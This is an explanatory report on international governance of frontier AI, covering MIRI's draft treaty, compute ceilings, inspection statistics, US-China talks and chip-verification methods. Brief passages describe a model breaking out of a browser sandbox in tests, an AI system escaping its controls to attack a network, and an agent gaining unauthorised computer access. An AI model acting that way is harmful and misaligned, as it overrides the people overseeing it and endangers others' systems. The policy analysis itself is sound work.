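# Global governance of frontier AI and the guarantee that dangerous capabilities are never rebuilt

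## What a guarantee against rebuilding would have to show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Some researchers have gone further and drafted plans for a global authority, an international body with binding powers over frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wrote a full agreement of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that superintelligence built under present conditions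 would probably kill everyone. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids research toward superintelligence.

An authority like this could promise that nobody is currently breaking the rules. It could also promise that a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that the agreement forbids, is gone and will never come back. The second promise is much harder to make, partly because of what a frontier system consists of.

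### The parts of a frontier system

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names computing power, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress, and treats the small pool of people who know how to combine them as a further constraint. The computing power comes from specialised chips. Researchers count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Frontier development requires, at a minimum, thousands of high-end chips for several months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of chips near hundreds of thousands by early 2025.

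Before a training run starts, developers choose an architecture (the layout of the computation), an optimisation algorithm (the rule for adjusting the model as it processes examples) and a set of numerical settings. They write these choices into code and feed in data such as text, program code and simulated tasks for the model to practise on. The run then adjusts the weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that make up the finished model. No engineer writes the model's behaviour by hand. The result is a file that its holder can copy like any other and run on far fewer chips than the training took.

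Some of these ingredients are much easier to track than others. Chips are expensive, and only a few factories make them. Baker and colleagues base their verification scheme on accounting for chip use, partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space. Skilled people are scarce too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, though counting every software engineer would bring the total to tens of millions. He doesn't expect this scarcity to last, because once AI systems can do AI research, a covert project would need compute but hardly any staff.

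The phrase "dangerous algorithm" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the method for training such a system, the code that carries out the method, or the weights that the code produced, and destroying one leaves the others. If inspectors erase the weights but the code and data survive, the owner can train the model again for the price of the chip time. If they erase the code as well, a researcher who remembers the method can rewrite it; Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. And if the code is gone and the researchers have scattered, a leftover copy of the weights still runs on standard software without any training. Even technical writers blur the terms, as when Baker and colleagues use "code" to mean mainly the training algorithms, which gives the method and its written form the same name. An official who announces that a dangerous algorithm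 no longer exists would have to say whether the method, the code or the weights are gone.

### What the authority would forbid

Scher and colleagues want above all to prevent superintelligence. They would halt progress before anyone builds human-level AI that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce a far more capable successor within months or a few years. Other proposals aim at narrower dangers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far each new frontier model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model at scale.

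Large-scale cyberattack is another of the dangers that motivate these plans, and here the capability has arrived. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates the model Astra as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The level comes from OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

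- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when a person supplies only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, all in the browser component V8. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI kept the capability but delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards and planned a release in which a small group of testers would get the most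 advanced cyber functions first.

A capability of this kind is hard to ban because whether a model has it depends on how one reads words such as "many" and "hardened", and in Astra's case on an assessment that the developer itself conducted. Showing that a model lacks the capability is harder still. Scher writes that putting an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities is not currently feasible, and MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research reports that in 2026 capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them. Drafters therefore rely on things they can measure, mainly a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation above which an agreement monitors or forbids an activity. A party could follow every such rule and still have the capability, and Baker and colleagues caution that someone still has to work out whether a technical rule of this sort addresses the policy concern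 behind it.

### Three claims an authority might make

Scher defines verification as any method that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules. How much confidence is needed depends on what the authority wants to claim.

The most modest claim is that a party complies today. To establish this, according to Baker and colleagues, the authority has to check that owners have truthfully described their declared uses of chips, that those uses are within the rules, that declared sites run nothing undeclared, and that no undeclared sites exist. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Nobody reaches certainty this way, and Baker and colleagues give 90% as an example of a chance of detection that a verifier might accept.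 The claim covers only the period that the inspectors examined.

A stronger claim is that the authority would find a violation in time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets "early and reliable warning signs" as the ideal. A warning is early enough if a response can still stop the project within the rebuild time, which is the interval between a violator's decision and a working dangerous system. Scher and colleagues discuss the difficulty in their own plan, which lets existing chips stay in use. A state that decided to flout the agreement might then move fast, whereas rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They accept the shorter warning to keep today's AI services, and rely on strong verification and political will to compensate.

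The strongest claim is that the capability will never return, even under future governments and with training methods not yet invented. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades, and add that even this "may not be practical". Baker and colleagues think that preventing a specific capability indefinitely is probably not viable, and would use verification to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

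### What inspectors learn from finding nothing

An authority making any of these claims would rest much of its case on inspections that turned up nothing, so it matters how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that an observer, before the inspection, gives a probability *p* that a state runs a hidden programme, and that the inspection would discover such a programme with probability *d*. Suppose also that inspectors never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hidden programme after a clean inspection is

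*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that a programme exists and inspectors miss it, and the denominator is the total chance that they find nothing. If ten of a hundred states hide a programme, *p* is 10%. When *d* is 80%, inspectors catch eight of the ten and miss two, so two of the 92 states with clean reports, or about 2.2%, have a hidden programme. When *d* is only 20%, they catch two and miss eight, so the share is eight in 98, or about 8.2%, and a clean report has barely lowered the observer's estimate from the original 10%.

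Under the general formula in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the 2.2% only to 2.4%. The starting probability matters much more. *Invasive species eradication*, which discusses when conservationists may declare a pest gone, treats a long run of zero detections as a measure of search effort but not, by itself, of success, because the probability of absence also depends on the prior. The inspection that brought a more trusting observer down to 2.2% would leave a suspicious rival who started at 50% at 16.7%, and both would be reasoning correctly from the same report.

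The value of *d* depends on the size of the violation, because inspectors who check a sample are good at ruling out large violations and poor at ruling out a single one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) calculates this effect for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The chance that an inspection campaign finds no warhead is roughly (1 − *κf*)<sup>*D*</sup>, where *f* is the share of objects that inspectors examine, *κ* is the chance that an examination recognises a warhead, and *D* is the number of warheads. For example, if inspectors examine one object in twenty and recognise a warhead 90% of the time, they would miss all of a hundred warheads in about 1% of campaigns but would miss a lone warhead in 95.5%. The lone warhead is the closer comparison for AI, since a violator may need only one copy of a forbidden system's weights.

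*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the years when Nigeria seemed to have eliminated wild polio. It estimates, for each month and district, how likely the health system was to detect the virus if it was present, through stool tests on paralysed children and through sewage samples. After 23 months without a detection from July 2014, the model gave an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus. But the virus had been circulating all along, and in July 2016 it was found in four patients and four healthy contacts in the state of Borno.

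An estimate of 85% is consistent with that. It is harder to defend an earlier study, cited by Nightingale and colleagues, which concluded that if the virus persisted, surveillance would find a case before the end of 2015 with a probability above 99%. The study most likely overestimated the reach of the surveillance, and an arms inspector could make the same mistake about *d*. The inspector's task is harder in one respect, because a covert AI programme, unlike poliovirus, would choose its location to evade detection.

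Repeating the inspection helps if each visit has an independent chance of discovering the programme. Seven clean inspections with *d* at 20% then provide about as much evidence as one with *d* at 80%. If the programme is somewhere inspectors never look, repeat visits add no evidence.

Repeated inspections can also raise confidence only up to a limit if the thing they look for can return. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, on a tapeworm in the Nordic countries, takes the doubt remaining after each year's survey and adds the chance that the parasite has arrived since. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on polio in Australia, derives the level at which confidence then stops rising. The same reasoning applies to a hidden AI programme. Suppose the chance of someone starting one is 2% a year and *d* is 20%. If the doubt about compliance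 is 10% before an inspection, a clean result lowers it to 8.2%, and the new year's risk raises it back to 10% by the next inspection. This cycle repeats for as long as the inspections stay clean. With *d* at 80%, the doubt settles at 2.5% before each inspection and 0.5% after it, but it never reaches zero. A clean record of any length can therefore support the claim that a party complies today, but not the claim that nobody will start again.

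### The case against a guarantee

One can combine these worries, which different authors raise separately, into an argument that no global authority could guarantee the permanent absence of a dangerous capability. This reconstructed argument has four premises.

1. **Copies and knowledge survive inspection.** Inspectors can watch a state delete its weights and its code. They cannot establish that no other copy exists, and they cannot make researchers forget a method.
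2. **The resources needed to rebuild shrink below what inspectors can see.** Better algorithms and better chips reduce what a given capability costs. A project that once filled a data centre will in time fit on equipment too small or too common to monitor.
3. **A response must arrive before the rebuilding is complete.** Noticing a violation takes time, and so does agreeing on what the evidence means and acting on it. All of this has to fit inside the rebuild time.
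4. **The institution must succeed at this for ever.** A violator needs to succeed once. The authority has to keep its access, its members and their willingness to act through every change of government and every new way of building AI.

Rebuilding remains possible because the knowledge survives. As the requirements for rebuilding shrink, detection becomes less likely and there is less time to respond. Because the guarantee has to hold forever, violators have an unlimited number of attempts. The argument concerns only guarantees, so a person could accept it and still think an authority would keep the danger small for decades.

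A defender of the guarantee has to refute some step of the argument against it. They could show that inspectors can account for every copy and everyone who knows the method, that rebuilding will always require something too large to hide, or that a response will always come before a violator finishes rebuilding. Dropping the words "for ever" would also avoid the argument, but the authority would then be promising less.

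## Proposals for a global authority, and which states accept one

Plans for a global authority give it some mix of four functions: scientific assessment, licensing, inspection and a monopoly on development. An assessment body gathers and publishes evidence about AI. It needs no power over anyone, but it sees only what laboratories choose to show, so it can't confirm that they comply. A licensing body decides who may train which models. This works only if states have first agreed to forbid unlicensed training. An inspection body checks that chip owners are doing what they declared, so it needs access to buildings, machines and records. A body with a monopoly would build frontier AI itself while its members stopped everyone else from doing so.

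If the authority held a monopoly, it could no longer promise that a dangerous capability had been eliminated, because its own laboratory might have it. It could promise only that the capability existed in one guarded place, and that would become false if a single thief copied the weights.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a global monopoly on advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.) Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have owned the most dangerous nuclear activities. The paper leaves aside how to persuade states to accept the moratorium.

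Most of the other plans start with a limit on computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above a fixed number of operations and commit the parties to negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that states first prevent the development of superintelligence for about twenty years, then build an international oversight system that includes a joint laboratory.

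*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run a model, license riskier systems, and hold developers to stricter liability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving much of the licensing into hardware by building tamper-proof limits and licences into chips and tracking each chip from factory to user.

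Scher and colleagues propose an authority that combines licensing with inspection. It would license only training that falls well short of the frontier. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI reliably act on human values, so they don't trust a regulator to decide which superintelligence is safe to build, or a joint project to build one. Their plan includes a joint project only at the end, as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

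### How much training each plan allows

The limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The table shows how long two clusters, one with 16 H100-equivalents and one with 10,000, would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip runs at half its peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Plan | Rule | FLOP | Time on 16 H100-equivalents | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
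| Scher and colleagues | Training needs approval above | 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 days | 34 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | No further training of a finished model above | 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 months | 5.6 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | No training at all above | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years | 2.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No training above | 10<sup>25</sup> | 40 years | 23 days |
| Miotti and Wasil; Aguirre | No training above | 10<sup>27</sup> | 4,000 years | 6.4 years |

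The lowest ceiling would forbid training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed was therefore also below what the leading companies were already using at the time.

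Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous capability, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Algorithms and data also keep improving, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on the day an agreement took effect might produce a considerably stronger model than one of the same size did in 2025.

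The proposal also sets 16 H100-equivalents as the largest cluster that anyone may own outside a monitored facility. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The reasoning is that an illegally large run would be infeasibly slow on so few chips. That holds for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would take about four years, but it is less convincing for the limit on further training of finished models. By the arithmetic in the table, the owner of a legal cluster could pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about five months, and could finish a run that needs approval in a little over two weeks. The chip rule alone gives little protection against these smaller violations, so the authority would have to rely on informants, intelligence agencies and the owner's honesty.

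### The MIRI draft, article by article

MIRI published the fifteen-article draft in November 2025, and a version appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. Scher and colleagues still concede in the abstract that the political will for the proposal does not exist.

Article I commits the parties not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it. Parties need not enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the article presumes that any development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector then need only show that a run was too large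 or that nobody approved it. This avoids disputes like those over OpenAI's Astra, where the verdict depends on what "hardened" means.

Article II also contains a rule against undercounting operations. An operation on short, imprecise numbers takes fewer computing resources than one on long numbers, so a developer might claim that it should count for less. Under the draft, the developer must count the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

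#### Who decides

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially consists of the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General runs the Technical Body, whose divisions track chips, check how owners use them, control research and collect information. Council members fund the regular budget. They may invite other states to debate with them and may add members later, but the draft gives no other state a right to a seat.

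The Council has two members and can take a proactive decision only by consensus, so either government can block one. Each can also veto a decision of the Technical Body. Scher and colleagues model the Council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that board has 35 members and takes most decisions by majority.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General alone may immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. So if someone published a method that made small training runs dangerous, the authority could lower its limits within hours, but it would need approval from both the United States and China to keep them low after the thirty days.

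The consensus rule could also let either founder block an inspection of its own sites, if approving a challenge inspection counts as a proactive decision. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries run independent verification efforts with their own intelligence services, so neither would depend entirely on the Technical Body for evidence. But intelligence collected from outside is a weaker basis for claiming that no undeclared site exists than the right to inspect suspected sites.

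#### Getting a licence

Article IV lets anyone train a model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the state must report the run to the Technical Body in advance and provide the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must give written approval before the run starts, and either may refuse or demand changes. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would therefore need signatures from two foreign governments, unless the authority had exempted that kind of work.

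During the run, the Technical Body can request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can pause training if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but the Technical Body can obtain the final model on request, so over the years the authority would accumulate copies of weights that it has to protect.

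The Director-General can exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, subject to the Council's veto. Some exemptions may allow training above the general ceiling, under supervision.

#### Chips and research

Under Article V, states must move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that the Technical Body monitors. These facilities must be accessible and few enough for inspectors to cover. Chips count as a cluster if they are housed together, work together on a task, or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection outside a data centre. The Technical Body also oversees the transfer and destruction of chips.

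The next two articles cover how chips are made and used. Article VI requires factories that make AI chips to accept monitoring or close, and it bans selling the chips or the machines for making them without the Technical Body's approval. Article VII requires monitored facilities to let inspectors confirm that their chips are not being used for forbidden training or research, and to shut down if inspectors cannot confirm this.

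Scher and colleagues would have preferred not to restrict research, but they include Article VIII because a limit on computation alone would leave developers free to advance through better algorithms. The article covers methods that would substantially raise the capability of general-purpose systems or sharply cut the computation they need. It also covers faster or more efficient AI chips, methods for making them, and techniques for training one model across many scattered sites. Such training would let a violator get around Article V by combining many small clusters that are each legal.

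Research in these areas is either "controlled" or "prohibited". Scientists may continue controlled research while the Technical Body monitors and reviews it, but nobody may conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research. The article expressly permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. MIRI cites the precedent of the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. Article IX requires each state to assign a domestic agency to enforce the research rules.

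Articles X to XII deal with suspected violations. Parties share what they learn, whistleblowers get protected channels, and any party may request a challenge inspection. A state that receives an inquiry has five days to respond. If the Council confirms a violation, it can respond with extra monitoring, sanctions or, at the extreme, military action.

#### Amendment, withdrawal and the end of the halt

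Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test new models in secure conditions so it can update the limits. The detailed results stay secret unless the Director-General decides publishing them would reduce the risk of extinction. Article XIV lets the Technical Body revise most definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto. A fundamental change needs an amendment that every Council member accepts. The parties review the whole agreement every three years.

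A state can leave under Article XV by giving twelve months' notice, four times what the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. During that year, the Council and the Technical Body may act to ensure that the departing state does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. In practice, a state leaving to escape limits would first have to give up chips or accept limits on them. A small country might comply under pressure. The United States or China seems less likely to, especially as each would keep its seat on the Council during the notice period and, under the ordinary voting rule, could block the Council's measures against itself.

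Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to negotiation, but they offer candidates:

- a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution.

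Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Each of these requires judgement, and no inspector could certify that a research field has matured. If governments used an amendment to lift the halt, the consensus rule would let either founder block it. The halt could therefore continue after one founder lost confidence in it, although that founder could still withdraw.

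The draft also leaves trained models in use, so the agreement would not remove capabilities that already existed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments wait until somebody has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, or one that can automate much of AI research, the authority will have to control the running of models as well as their training. They expect that to be more invasive.

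### Whose consent a halt needs

A treaty that required every state's signature would give each state a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition could succeed without universal membership, because a few firms control the supply of nearly all AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If the coalition controls those firms, it can refuse chips to any state that stays outside. That state would then be unable to build a frontier system, and would have a reason to join if it wanted chips for permitted purposes.

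A pause by one country, or even by two that restrain only themselves, would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China that they did not enforce on anyone else might gain a couple of years. Their plan therefore combines an agreement between the two powers with pressure on all other states, which would be offered security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and would face sanctions if they still refused. With these measures, they expect nearly all other states to join.

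This makes some governments' consent much more important than others'. The United States and China matter most because most frontier development happens there. The Netherlands matters because of ASML, and Taiwan because of TSMC. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard to include in any treaty that China joins. It does not belong to the NPT, for example, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Most other governments could delay the coalition or make it more expensive, but on this argument they could not prevent it from working.

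Controlling a factory gives no control over the chips it has already sold. Scher and colleagues accept this and want intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to find those chips, because they expect some owners to refuse to come forward and the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips.

Recent export controls are a discouraging precedent, because restricting chips at their source has not been enough to control where they end up. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing the company's chips. Chinese companies have also been able to rent computing power from data centres in third countries. The proposed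 coalition would have an advantage over these controls, because China, one of the world's largest buyers, would be helping to enforce the restrictions instead of being their target.

Export controls also give the target country a reason to build its own chip supply chain. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training the next version of its main model, Qwen, on in-house chips, and Gulf News reports that DeepSeek is using Huawei's chips for its next flagship model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. While China belongs to the coalition, this second supply chain must be monitored too. If China left, it would keep the supply chain, and the other members would have lost their main means of pressure. As Chinese chips improve, the coalition argument depends less on controlling factories and more on China's continued agreement.

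Nuclear history gives another reason for doubt. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, but they note that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired weapons, and that North Korea left. A treaty meant to limit the spread of weapons can count as a success if it restrains most states most of the time. But Scher and colleagues hold that even one exception would be intolerable for superintelligence, so a coalition would have to do better than the NPT has.

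Other states might also object to admitting inspectors and giving up research while two governments write the rules and hold the vetoes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement reflects where the power lies, and they expect states with large economies or armies to join only if membership serves their own interests. Britain, France or India might well demand a seat on the Council as a condition of joining. Each new member would make the agreement more acceptable but also harder to operate because of the consensus rule.

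All of this assumes that the two leading powers, the United States and China, want a halt. Scher and colleagues refer to a "very ASI-concerned coalition" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Control over chips could help such a coalition deal with third countries, but it does not help form one, and the United States currently uses that control against China, the partner it would need.

### How far governments have gone

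In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states and other interested parties. Neither can license a training run, enter a data centre or give an order to a company, and no state has to follow their recommendations.

The United States rejected global governance of AI in February 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also called for caution about its "bad elements". But the same report quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who wants Congress to pause advanced development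 and ban superintelligence.

Finland and Norway issued a joint call on AI governance in September 2026, and other states have signed it since. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, for a framework with independent oversight. Future negotiators can use such appeals to see which states are supportive, but the appeals bind no state, and a Secretary-General cannot impose a framework on UN members.

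#### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

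ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages that each government published. In both, the governments agree to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November and to set up the channel. The passages do not mention licences, inspections or limits on training. Their wording matches closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where Beijing refers to AI. The American term could mislead readers of the MIRI draft, because the dialogue is not about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

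Bessent described somewhat wider ambitions in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, and warned against illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods would help any later authority, which would need both countries to agree on what a test result means. But each country would still test its own models and decide for itself how to act on the results.

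Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it always under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also not said which operations the understanding covers or how much human involvement would satisfy it, so it would currently be hard to show that a state had broken it.

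The next round of the AI dialogue was due eight days after that meeting, on the 27th, a date both sides had confirmed according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the round would take place that month. It is unclear whether it did. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks closer to the subject of licensing.

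#### What the incident channel could do

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, though it still needs supporting rules and staff. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

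A channel like this is useful when each side wants the other to know the truth. If an American company's system escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese network, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel does little to support the three claims that an authority might make about compliance, because a government hiding a forbidden project would have no reason to report it.

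MIRI sets out a path from present conditions to its full agreement, and the talks have reached one of the early steps. The two countries first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips and research. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, make regular disclosures about powerful systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They negotiate verifiable limits only after these steps. The incident channel resembles the secure channels, but the September announcement did not include the disclosures or the advance notice.

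Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze, and the United States does not want to give up its advantage. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a way for the two sides to understand the risks and build confidence.

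None of these international steps obliges either country to limit its own AI development, and the legally binding rules are national. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese officials objected at once, but companies under American jurisdiction must comply whether or not Beijing agrees. The restrictions cover who may use the chips, and they don't limit what an American company may train with them.

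## Monitoring AI chips at declared and hidden sites

A limit on AI training works only if inspectors can find the chips and find out how their owners used them. Most plans monitor chips, which are easier to track than data or code. Electricity is easy to meter, but it has too many other uses to be a good indicator of AI training.

AI chip production depends on a few companies, including some beyond Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging used to assemble them. An authority could therefore count almost every new chip by monitoring a handful of sites.

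Large clusters are also hard to overlook, since 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), energy monitoring can reveal a large cluster and roughly estimate the FLOP it performs, and infrared images can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Inspectors need some form of access to a cluster to find out what it is computing.

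They also need to know how quickly a cluster could exceed a compute limit. If an H100 does useful work at 40% of its peak speed, rather than the 50% assumed in the earlier table of limits, it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the strictest ceiling in any of the plans, in about three days.

### Checking what a declared cluster did

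The owner of a declared site has reported it to the authority, so inspectors know where it is and can visit. That doesn't tell them much about the work going on inside. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a harmless model and a forbidden one can train on the same hardware and differ only in their code and data. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Shavit designed a procedure for reconstructing what the chips did, on the assumption that the owner may have a state's resources and will break the rules only if they can still appear to be keeping them. It has six steps:

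1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a fragment of the model.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the fragment, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce. It stores the hash where the owner can't alter it, while the owner keeps the fragment.
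3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and checkpoints of the whole model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner produces the transcript of the run that it came from. Inspectors choose a few stretches of that run, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each one, and repeat the training up to the next checkpoint.
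6. If the weights they get nearly match the recorded ones, they accept the transcript as genuine and use it to check how much computation the run took, what data went in and what the finished model can do.

The procedure works because a fragment consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a different training history would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. Inspectors accept a near match in the last step because small hardware errors cause slight differences in the numbers even when the training is repeated faithfully. They repeat only a few stretches because rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training.

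Owners would not want to hand their data and weights to a foreign inspector. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world. The owner loads the transcript there, and the inspectors learn whether it passed without seeing its contents.

#### How many chips to inspect

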